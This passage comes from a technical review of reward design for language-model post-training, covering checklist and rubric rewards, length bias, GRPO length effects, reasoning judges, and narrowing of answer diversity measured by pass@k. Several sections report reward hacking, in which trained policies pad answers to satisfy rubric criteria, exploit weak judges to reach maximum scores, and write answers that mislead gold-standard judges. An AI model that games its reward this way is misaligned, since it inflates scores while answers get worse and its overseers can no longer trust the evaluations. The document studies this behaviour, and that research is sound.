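| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| 72B judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
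| 72B judge and programs, with checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The Skywork reward model improved chat the most but lowered two of the three instruction-following scores. The checklist was the only reward source in the table that raised all five scores. The same 72-billion-parameter judge lowered four of the five when used without a checklist, so the judge's size doesn't explain the checklist's advantage. The gain on IFEval is small, and Viswanathan and colleagues say their scores on that benchmark varied moderately.

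*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) compares rewards under both DPO and GRPO. Its reward model, ReVeR, generates criteria from the request before receiving any answers. It divides them into hard rules, which an answer either meets or breaks, and principles, which an answer can meet to some degree. It uses principles only to choose between answers that meet the same number of hard rules.

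ReVeR's judge can also run short programs. In one example, the answer had to use the letter p at least 15 times. ReVeR's program counted 16 uses in one answer and 13 in the other. The judge in Rubric-ARM, an earlier rubric-based reward model, did not use a program to count and preferred the answer with 13.

The next table shows the results of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with these rewards and a third, Rubric-RM. The IFEval column averages the benchmark's four accuracy measures. MulDimIF also tests how well a model follows constraints.

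| Training | IFEval | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.0 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.1 |
| DPO, Rubric-RM | 78.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 | 52.5 |
| DPO, Rubric-ARM | 80.3 | 54.4 | 53.5 | 53.4 |
| DPO, ReVeR | 81.7 | 58.7 | 54.2 | 54.8 |
| GRPO, Rubric-RM | 80.0 | 51.3 | 56.0 | 54.0 |
| GRPO, Rubric-ARM | 73.8 | 39.3 | 62.0 | 55.6 |
| GRPO, ReVeR | 81.1 | 58.7 | 52.5 | 52.5 |

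Training with ReVeR gave the best instruction-following scores under both algorithms, while chat scores rose slightly under DPO and fell slightly under GRPO. Training with Rubric-ARM under GRPO produced the largest chat gain but the worst instruction-following score. After that run, 133 of the policy's 541 IFEval answers ended with a summary or an assessment of the answer itself, compared with 10 before training.

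These endings may have broken constraints that the rest of the answer met. Under strict scoring, the share of IFEval prompts on which the policy met every constraint fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. Under more lenient scoring, which makes small changes to an answer before checking it, the share rose from 74.5% to 75.4%. The policy could apparently still follow many of the instructions it failed under strict scoring.

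DPO with the same Rubric-ARM reward did not cause this damage, probably because few answers in its fixed set had the endings that the reward favors.

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested only chat. Its judge lists the differences between two answers and labels each one material or immaterial before choosing the better answer. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the request mentions them. After DPO on this judge's preferences, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a length-controlled AlpacaEval score of 42.5, one point above the Skywork result. The paper's figures for Skywork and several other methods are identical to those of Viswanathan and colleagues, so they probably come from the earlier experiments. Other differences in training could easily account for the one-point gap.

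### How much of the gain is length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) identified length as a driver of the gains from reward models. Both chat benchmarks report raw and length-corrected scores, so readers can compare the gains over the starting model with and without the correction.

| Benchmark and training | Raw gain | Gain after correction |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, DPO with *RIGHTDIFF* | 13.6 | 6.3 |
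| AlpacaEval, DPO with Skywork | 11.3 | 5.3 |
| AlpacaEval, DPO with checklists | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Arena-Hard, GRPO with Rubric-ARM | 9.1 | 2.5 |
| Arena-Hard, DPO with Skywork | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| Arena-Hard, DPO with checklists | 3.3 | 5.6 |

On AlpacaEval, more than half of each gain disappears after the correction. Chen, Huang and colleagues present their judge as resistant to length shortcuts, but their policy keeps 46% of its raw gain, about the same as the Skywork policy's 47%. Most of the Rubric-ARM gain also depends on style.

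The other two Arena-Hard gains grow after the correction, so length and formatting can't be their main source. A length correction can also remove some of the real improvement, because an answer may be longer when it contains more useful information. Not all judges favor length, and in Qian's experiment with Chinese essays, the judge usually chose the shorter essay.

The training algorithm can lengthen answers too. In its original form, GRPO averages the update over the tokens of each answer, so every token in answer $i$ has a weight of

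$$\frac{A_i}{T_i}$$

where $A_i$ is the answer's advantage and $T_i$ its length. If a bad answer has an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of −0.01 when the answer is 100 tokens long, but only −0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that this favors longer answers among the wrong ones and shorter answers among the correct ones. With a judge's scores, the same applies to answers below and above the group's average.

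*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports this explanation. In its experiments, a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct answers. *R²PO* (2026) compared early and later GRPO checkpoints on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. The average wrong answer grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while the average correct answer stayed at 212. This matches the prediction, but a 14-token difference on so few problems is weak evidence.

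This averaging can't explain the length effects in the DPO results, because DPO's loss uses the total log-probability of each answer. The averaging also pushes good answers to become shorter, so if a model's best answers grow longer during judge training, the reward is a more likely cause.

### When rubric scores rise and answers get worse

Rubrics encourage longer answers because most criteria reward including something. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on including facts, disclaimers or formatting, and only 8.6% was on being correct or leaving something out.

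Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. In one pair of runs, the judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with a panel of three frontier models on individual criteria about 92% of the time. After the medical run with this judge, the panel compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it.

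Ratings made without the rubric help explain the reversal. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Language models also gave these ratings, but a general bias toward long answers would have favored the trained model, so the result probably reflects a real loss of quality. However, each setting had only one training run, and no people compared the answers.

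A weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, added a second problem. In another pair of runs, its reward rose while the panel's scores leveled off. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited the policy with meeting. In the medical run, the share of these credits that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% at the start to 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

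GPT-4o-mini often gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the required claim. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but about one seventh as often. Part of the HealthBench gain in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, may come from such mistakes. But some improvement remained under a better check. In Mahmoud and colleagues' run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and lost only a quarter of its gain by step 450.

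They also found a way to decide when to stop training without the panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the test measures how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. No reward depended on these probabilities, so training did not reward the policy for manipulating them.

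*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of the damage to the way trainers add up the criteria. It uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro to score answers to medical questions on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score under criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the training reward. Appropriateness is scored on other criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were never used in training, such as not burying an urgent referral in text.

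The usual reward is a weighted sum. If $s_i$ is 1 when an answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

An answer that misses the most important point can therefore make up the lost points by meeting several easy criteria. The paper tests this incentive before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical questions. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

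The proposed remedy, ProRubric, puts related criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them:

$$R_{\text{group}} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} s_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

where $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$. Suppose a rubric has two groups of three equally weighted criteria. An answer that meets two criteria in each group scores 0.67 under the sum and 0 under grouping. An answer that meets all of one group and none of the other scores 0.5 under both, so the two rewards rank these answers in opposite orders. ProRubric also adds a failure clause to each group, such as a delay to urgent care, which cancels the group's credit.

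These are the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs per reward:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When the reward was a weighted sum of the criteria, the model's answers became four times as long. Coverage rose, but appropriateness fell by more than half. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the model wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria. Lowering the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely improved appropriateness, while grouping the same criteria recovered almost nine points, so length wasn't the main problem.

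The remedy is only partial, because appropriateness stays 17 points below its starting level. Credit still adds up across groups, and ProRubric's answers were about three times as long as the original model's. A judge that reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score did about as well as ProRubric. This less vulnerable design had already performed best in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried removing the criteria that describe mistakes to avoid, and the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. The criteria may still have helped, because that score measures coverage, which can rise while appropriateness falls.

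In medicine, imitation did better than any of these rewards. After training on example answers from the same dataset, Qwen3-4B scored 66.3 for appropriateness and about matched ProRubric on HealthBench. But in science, imitation lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond by 5.1 points, while the weighted-sum reward raised it by 3.6 points. A rubric reward can therefore improve accuracy on science questions with checkable answers, even when training doesn't score answers as right or wrong.

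The harm also depends on the task. The weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue on a smaller set of prompts, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Two judges without a rubric preferred the trained model's writing in at least 98% of comparisons, but both preferred the original model in medicine. The paper has no firm explanation for the improvement in writing.

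As another remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out criteria at random during training. To detect reward hacking, its protocol uses a stronger judge from a different model family, like the panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. Even such a judge can be wrong about a policy that has trained for long enough.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a controlled study of training with judge rewards. They treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores, on a scale from 0 to 9, as the gold standard for answer quality. They used about 164,000 of these scores to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they learned to do by imitating GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning.

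Each judge then supplied the reward for GRPO training of three smaller instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training lasted up to 1,200 steps, and the gold-standard judge scored the trained models' responses to 1,000 new requests.

Policies soon learned to exploit the judges that didn't reason. Most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their score from the gold-standard judge rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics from the gold-standard judge raised its agreement with that judge from 87.8 to 89.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect, but the policies still exploited it.

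With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard score kept rising, fastest after about 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the policies' very high scores came partly from answers that misled the gold-standard judge and other judges.

With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, slightly above DeepSeek-R1. That benchmark uses different requests and compares answers in pairs, so changing the judge, format and test set did not reveal the problem. A high score from an independent judge is weak evidence of better answers unless someone also reads them. These runs were long, and the other two policies scored much lower on Arena-Hard-V2, so other judge-trained models may not behave this way.

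### Accurate judges and useful rewards

Developers usually choose a judge by testing it on a fixed set of answers, but Huang and colleagues found with their fine-tuned mathematics verifier that such tests are a poor guide to how well a scorer works as a reward. Liu and colleagues trained another 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge without having it imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning. Its agreement with the gold standard was 85.1, compared with 85.9 for the judge trained by imitation. Yet policies exploited the judge trained without imitation, earning high scores from it but not from the gold standard. With the imitation-trained judge, the gold-standard score kept rising, but misleading answers produced part of that rise, so it doesn't establish that this judge is a better reward.

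A judge can also learn shortcuts during its own training. When Chen, Huang and colleagues rewarded their judge only for picking the right answer, its accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of judges. But the share of its correct choices made for unsupported reasons rose from 11.5% to 21.6%, and its accuracy fell on RM-Bench, which includes misleading differences in style. Also rewarding the judge for finding the right differences between answers reduced that share to 5.1% and raised accuracy on both tests.

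Liu and Wang saw a similar conflict when they trained ReVeR's rubric writer to help the judge pick preferred answers. The judge's average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but on instruction-following requests, the score for overlap between the rubrics and experts' criteria fell from 46.3 to 38.1. General qualities such as accuracy replaced explicit requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish. Two answers often tie on a strict requirement, and the rubric writer received no reward for a tie, so the reward favored criteria with graded scores.

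Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison of judge accuracy and training results in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a small model's internal activations to predict whether GPT-4o would consider a criterion met, instead of having the small model write a verdict. They then used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base on science questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*. The table shows each judge's agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect) and the rubric score of the policy trained with that judge.

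| Judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Policy's rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.232 |
| Probe on Qwen3-0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe on Qwen3-1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe on Qwen3-4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe on Qwen3-8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts from Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The most accurate probe trained the weakest policy. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave so many answers nearly the same extreme score that GRPO had little difference to learn from. Judging with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe also took less than a tenth as long as judging with written verdicts. GPT-4o supplied the probes' training labels and graded the final policies, so the rubric scores may share its biases.

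Two further checks suggest that the best policy did improve in substance. Its accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred its answers to the starting model's on 72 of 100 questions. But the starting model was a pretrained model, so some of the gain may again come from finishing answers in a usable form.

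## Whether the reward or the training narrows a model's answers

In this section, "narrowing" means that a model gives fewer distinct answers when it receives the same prompt many times. Varied answers matter when somebody wants several ideas for a story, or when a program picks the best of many attempts at a hard problem. "Narrowing" can also mean that a model loses skills its reward didn't cover, as Evon did when it stopped answering in Indian languages.

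### What repeated attempts reveal

Most of the evidence uses pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. A model that always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 0.80 and a pass@64 of 0.80. A model that solves every problem 30% of the time has a pass@1 of only 0.30, but its pass@64 is almost 1.

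This score measures variety only indirectly. A model that always writes the same correct proof gets a perfect score at every $k$. The score drops only when narrowing removes the model's last working way to reach an answer.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with rule-based rewards with their starting models. In mathematics, programming and questions about images, the trained models led when each model had one attempt per problem ($k = 1$), but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$.

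The gap widened with training. These are the results of training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty:

| Training step | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
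| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Pass@256 fell even on the training problems, so the loss isn't just a failure to generalize. The choice of algorithm mattered less than the length of training. In a comparison of six algorithms, pass@256 on the test problems ranged from 67.0 to 69.7, and three of the six still scored slightly above the starting model. GRPO's figures in that comparison match those from step 150.

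Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. With repeated attempts at AIME 2024, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. By contrast, imitating a stronger model's reasoning raised pass@k at every $k$ they tested.

### Lucky guesses and longer training

The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing has a 64% chance of finding it within 1,024 attempts, so a high pass@1024 can come from guessing alone. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore count an attempt only if the answer is right and a language model judges the reasoning sound.

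The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after training on mathematics with a rule-based reward. On ordinary pass@k, the starting model caught up with the trained one as $k$ increased. On the stricter measure, the paper's 2026 version shows the trained model ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva.

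Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward that checks only the final answer can improve reasoning. Suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 20%. The average reward is 0.55, so sound attempts score 0.35 above it on average and faulty ones 0.35 below. GRPO then makes sound reasoning more common. The argument doesn't show that the model keeps using several sound methods.

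Guessing can't explain all of the starting models' success. Yue and colleagues read their starting model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. Correct code is harder to guess because it has to pass tests, but the two teams' findings on programming conflict. Yue and colleagues saw starting models overtake trained ones, while Wen and colleagues found that one trained model, AceReason-Nemotron-7B, kept its lead on most versions of LiveCodeBench. The models and training recipes differed, so both results may be right.

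Liu and colleagues gave another reply in *ProRL* (2025), a paper on longer training. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team suspected that earlier experiments covered a single subject and stopped before the models had really begun to explore. They found new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged some drop in pass@k. In the table above, longer training on one subject made the drop larger, so longer training probably helps only if the problems are also more varied.

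Tool-use tasks may leave more room for new skills. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that training expanded the set of problems such agents could solve, but the gain came from a small number of hard problems and appeared only at large $k$.

### Problems gained and problems lost

A model can gain the ability to solve some problems even as its average falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems during the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model became able to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts before training, mostly early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number.

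Chance could account for some of these gains, because a problem that a model solves once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256. It doesn't explain the losses, which Yuan and colleagues trace to training on problems that the model can already solve. If one of eight sampled answers is correct, $p$ is probably around 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already so close to 1 that training can't noticeably raise it. But the updates still concentrate probability on the solutions the model favors.

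This concentration also spreads from one problem to others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained this way gave fewer distinct answers than their starting models, even to questions they hadn't solved during training.

When Yuan and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the starting model's. Standard GRPO would learn nothing from a group of only wrong answers, but here each wrong answer counted as −1, so training shifted probability from those answers to ones the model hadn't tried.

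Their full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), weights each problem according to how much its pass@k could still improve with practice. The next table compares BBG with W-RF. Both methods give less weight to successes than to failures.

| Training | OlympiadBench, pass@1 | OlympiadBench, pass@256 | Minerva, pass@1 | Minerva, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
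| W-RF, 20 passes through the data | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| W-RF, 5 passes | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
| BBG | 37.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 81.1 |

With REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that weights all problems and outcomes equally, pass@256 was only 68.7 on OlympiadBench and 72.4 on Minerva. All of these runs checked answers in the same way, so the differences between them are the best evidence that much of the loss comes from how training uses a reward rather than from what the reward checks. BBG avoided the loss, but its pass@1 was between 1.4 and 1.8 points below that of the longer W-RF run. The experiments used one mathematics training set and models of about 7 billion parameters, so the results could differ with other training data or model sizes.

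### Why one correct answer pulls ahead

If every correct answer gets a reward of 1, expected reward is the same however a model distributes its responses among the correct answers, as Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. A model that always gives the same correct answer scores as high as one that alternates among twenty. The reward alone therefore neither favors a single answer nor protects variety.

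The updates do favor one. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers the remaining 30%. In a simple model of training, each answer has a score $s$, its probability is proportional to $e^s$, and one step changes the score by

$$\Delta s_i = p_i\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

where $p_i$ is the answer's probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar{r}$ the average reward, here 0.7. The score of A rises by 0.18 and that of B by only 0.03, because the model samples A six times as often. After the step, A has a probability of 67.5%, wrong answers 22.8% and B 9.7%. Answer B has become less likely even though it is correct.

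Sampling adds to this effect. In 43% of groups of eight answers, B never appears, and training then reinforces only A. The process slows as wrong answers disappear, since the average reward approaches 1, but A keeps its lead.

In theory, a KL penalty should help keep a model's answers from narrowing. The ideally tuned model preserves the starting model's odds between any two answers with equal rewards. With a light penalty, this model is close to the starting model with its wrong answers removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model.

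Real networks can't match that ideal exactly, and a light penalty may then favor the wrong compromise. Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers, three of them correct. One policy spreads its probability over the correct answers in the starting model's proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. Another gives a single correct answer 88% of the time and is wrong only 2% of the time. The formula implies that the concentrated policy has the higher total of reward minus penalty whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.064. Both *DeepSeekMath* and *DeepSeek-R1* used lower penalty weights.

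When a reward has more than two values, even the ideal solution to the training objective narrows a model's answers. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that a difference $\Delta r$ between the rewards of two answers multiplies the odds between them by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose a judge gives two good stories 0.81 and 0.80. With the weight used for *DeepSeek-R1*, 0.001, that difference multiplies the odds of the first story over the second by about 22,000. A rule that passes both stories leaves their odds unchanged. The theory therefore predicts that finely graded rewards narrow a model's answers more than pass-or-fail rewards do, other things being equal.

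*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows how an entropy bonus relates to the KL penalty:

$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ favors variety, while the other term favors answers that were likely under the starting model. With either term in the objective, the ideal policy gives every answer a nonzero probability. This rules out complete collapse, but an answer with a probability of one in a trillion will almost never be sampled.

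Neither term has reliably solved the problem. When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, pass@1 hardly changed, but pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty. They also tested whether low entropy explains the loss by sampling from the trained model more randomly until its entropy matched the starting model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. One reason may be that entropy also includes variety among wrong answers. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose measuring and rewarding entropy only among valid answers.

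### Sameness in open-ended writing

The older evidence on open-ended answers concerns reward models trained on human preferences. Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that tuning a model with human feedback made its answers more alike, both for a single prompt and across prompts. Jiang and colleagues (2025) later found strong similarity among the outputs of many families of tuned models. This account of both findings comes from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), in which Karouzos, Tan and Aletras looked for the stage of training at which the variety disappears.

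They used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after every training stage. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they sampled 16 answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, ignoring any written reasoning. The figures below show this variety as a percentage of the pretrained model's, averaged over the tasks.

| Version | Change from imitation | Change from DPO | Change from reinforcement learning | Variety left |
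|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

Most of the loss came from imitation, which uses no reward. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think version lost more at this stage because its examples came from only two models. Researchers who compare a pretrained model with a finished one can therefore blame the reward for a loss that happened before the reward was introduced.

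The models that wrote better stories also wrote less varied ones. On a set of creative-writing prompts, a judge preferred the finished models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories among the 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The models trained only by reinforcement learning, with rewards that didn't cover creative writing, kept nearly all of their variety but won only half of their comparisons.

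Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, so losing it does not hurt the user. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained on HumanEval, a programming test, but 57% to 64% remained on mathematics and 83% on IFEval, a test of instruction following.

Among the models trained only by reinforcement learning, those trained on instruction-following rewards kept 99% of the variety and those trained on programming rewards kept 88%, with mathematics in between. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that more specific rewards narrow answers more. However, the training problems changed along with the reward, so the subject matter could be responsible. These models also improved little on the tests. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the pretrained model. They may have kept their variety partly because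 training had changed them so little.

### Rewards that pay for variety

A trainer can change the reward so that rare good answers catch up with common ones. GX-Chen and colleagues call their version Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). As the project's web page describes it, MARA raises the reward of good answers that the starting model rarely gives. Under the formula for the ideally tuned model, two answers become equally likely when

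$$r(a) - r(b) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

If the starting model is 100 times as likely to write $b$ as $a$, and $\beta$ is 0.04, then $a$ needs an extra reward of about 0.18 to become as likely as $b$. GX-Chen and colleagues report greater variety with no loss of quality for language models and for a model that designs molecules.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome. In the example above, the correct answer B would receive six times as much reward as A each time it appeared, which makes up for B appearing one sixth as often. Long answers each have a tiny probability, so a trainer would first have to group them into outcomes, for instance by final result.

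A reference-likelihood reward can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. *DARL* (2026) found that entropy dropped quickly when the reward was RLPR's mean token probability. With DARL's own reward, which encourages answers that differ from the reference, entropy fell just as fast at first but later stayed higher than under RLPR. In models that reason about images, *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) found that the variety of reasoning dropped sharply within 20 steps of GRPO. It added a reward for groups of answers that use different strategies.

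All such rewards depend on a definition of "different", and a poor one is easy to exploit. Karouzos and colleagues found that, on the creative-writing prompts, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A bonus for unusual word sequences would have rewarded that change.

The loss of quality is less certain than the benefit. BBG lowered single-attempt accuracy by a point or two on most benchmarks, but it changes how training weights problems and doesn't reward variety itself. A user who reads only one answer would notice the lower quality without benefiting from the variety.

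### Changing the reward and keeping the algorithm

Separating the reward's effect from the optimization's requires holding one fixed while varying the other. Kwiatkowski and colleagues did this for short mathematics answers. With log-probability rewards, the model was much less accurate when sampled than when decoded greedily, while the binary reward left almost no gap. The reward therefore affected how widely the model spread its probability. But a spread over one right and several wrong answers isn't useful variety, and the log-probability reward also adds an imitation term to the update.

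One comparison on open-ended tasks found almost no difference in how varied the answers were. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) measured Self-BLEU, the overlap in wording among answers to the same prompt. Self-BLEU was 24.0 after training with rules derived from reference answers, 23.9 after training with a reward model and 23.7 for the instruction-tuned model. These differences are too small to matter, and more overlap means less variety, so the scores don't support the paper's claim that its own method increases diversity.

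*Re:Form* (2025) comes closest to varying both factors. It trained models to write formal specifications, precise statements of what a program must do. Without KL and entropy terms, the trained models' specifications were less varied than those of the imitation-trained model. With both terms but no reward for passing verification, they were more varied than those of any other model tested. Adding the verification reward reduced variety to about the level of the imitation-trained model. Both the reward and the regularization had large effects. The paper measured variety by the spread of the specifications' numerical representations, which doesn't distinguish useful alternatives from mistakes, so some of the variety that the verification reward removed may have been mistakes.

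The training algorithm can also affect how much a model's answers narrow. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) argues that the loss of entropy doesn't depend on any particular algorithm, which fits the small differences among the six that Yue and colleagues compared, but those six are closely related. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) replaces their usual update with a different one and reports that answers stay varied under a checkable reward.

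No experiment described here compares the variety of answers at equal quality across several kinds of reward and several training procedures on the same prompts, so the exact contribution of each is unknown. For pass-or-fail rewards in mathematics, the optimization probably causes most of the avoidable loss of variety, because changing how training used the same check removed nearly all of the decline in pass@256. For judges and reward models, the reward may well cause a larger share, since even small differences in score can concentrate the ideal solution on one answer. This still needs a direct test, such as training two copies of one model on the same writing prompts, one with a judge's full scores and the other with those scores reduced to pass or fail.

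## Whether combining rewards removes the trade-offs

Many of the losses described so far, including those in *RLMR*, occurred when training used only one reward. Whether using several rewards avoids these losses depends on how the trainer combines the scores and how reliable each score is.

### Ways to combine rewards

The four invented answers about bridges show how much the formula matters. The rule gave 1 to the two answers within the word limit and 0 to the others, and the judge rated the four answers 8, 3, 9 and 4. Dividing the ratings by 10 gives the two scores similar ranges. A sum adds them. A gate multiplies them, so quality counts only if the answer passes the rule. A fallback gives 1 to every answer that passes and uses the judge's score only for answers that fail. Under GRPO, the advantages are:

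| Answer | Sum | Gate | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Short and informative | +1.36 | +1.61 | +0.70 |
| 2. Short and empty | +0.39 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| 3. Long and excellent | −0.39 | −0.84 | +0.30 |
| 4. Long and vague | −1.36 | −0.84 | −1.71 |

The sum still reinforces the empty answer, while the gate leaves it almost unchanged. The fallback treats the empty and informative answers alike, and also reinforces the excellent answer that ignored the word limit.

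A sum depends on the scale of each reward. If the judge's ratings had stayed between 1 and 10, Answers 1 and 3 would tie at 9, because obeying the limit would be worth only one point of quality. GRPO's normalization doesn't correct this, since it rescales the total, not the separate scores. A gate that multiplies the rewards needs no weight, but the model learns nothing when every answer in a group fails the check. *RLMR*'s penalty and CALIF's conditional bonus are less strict versions of the gate.

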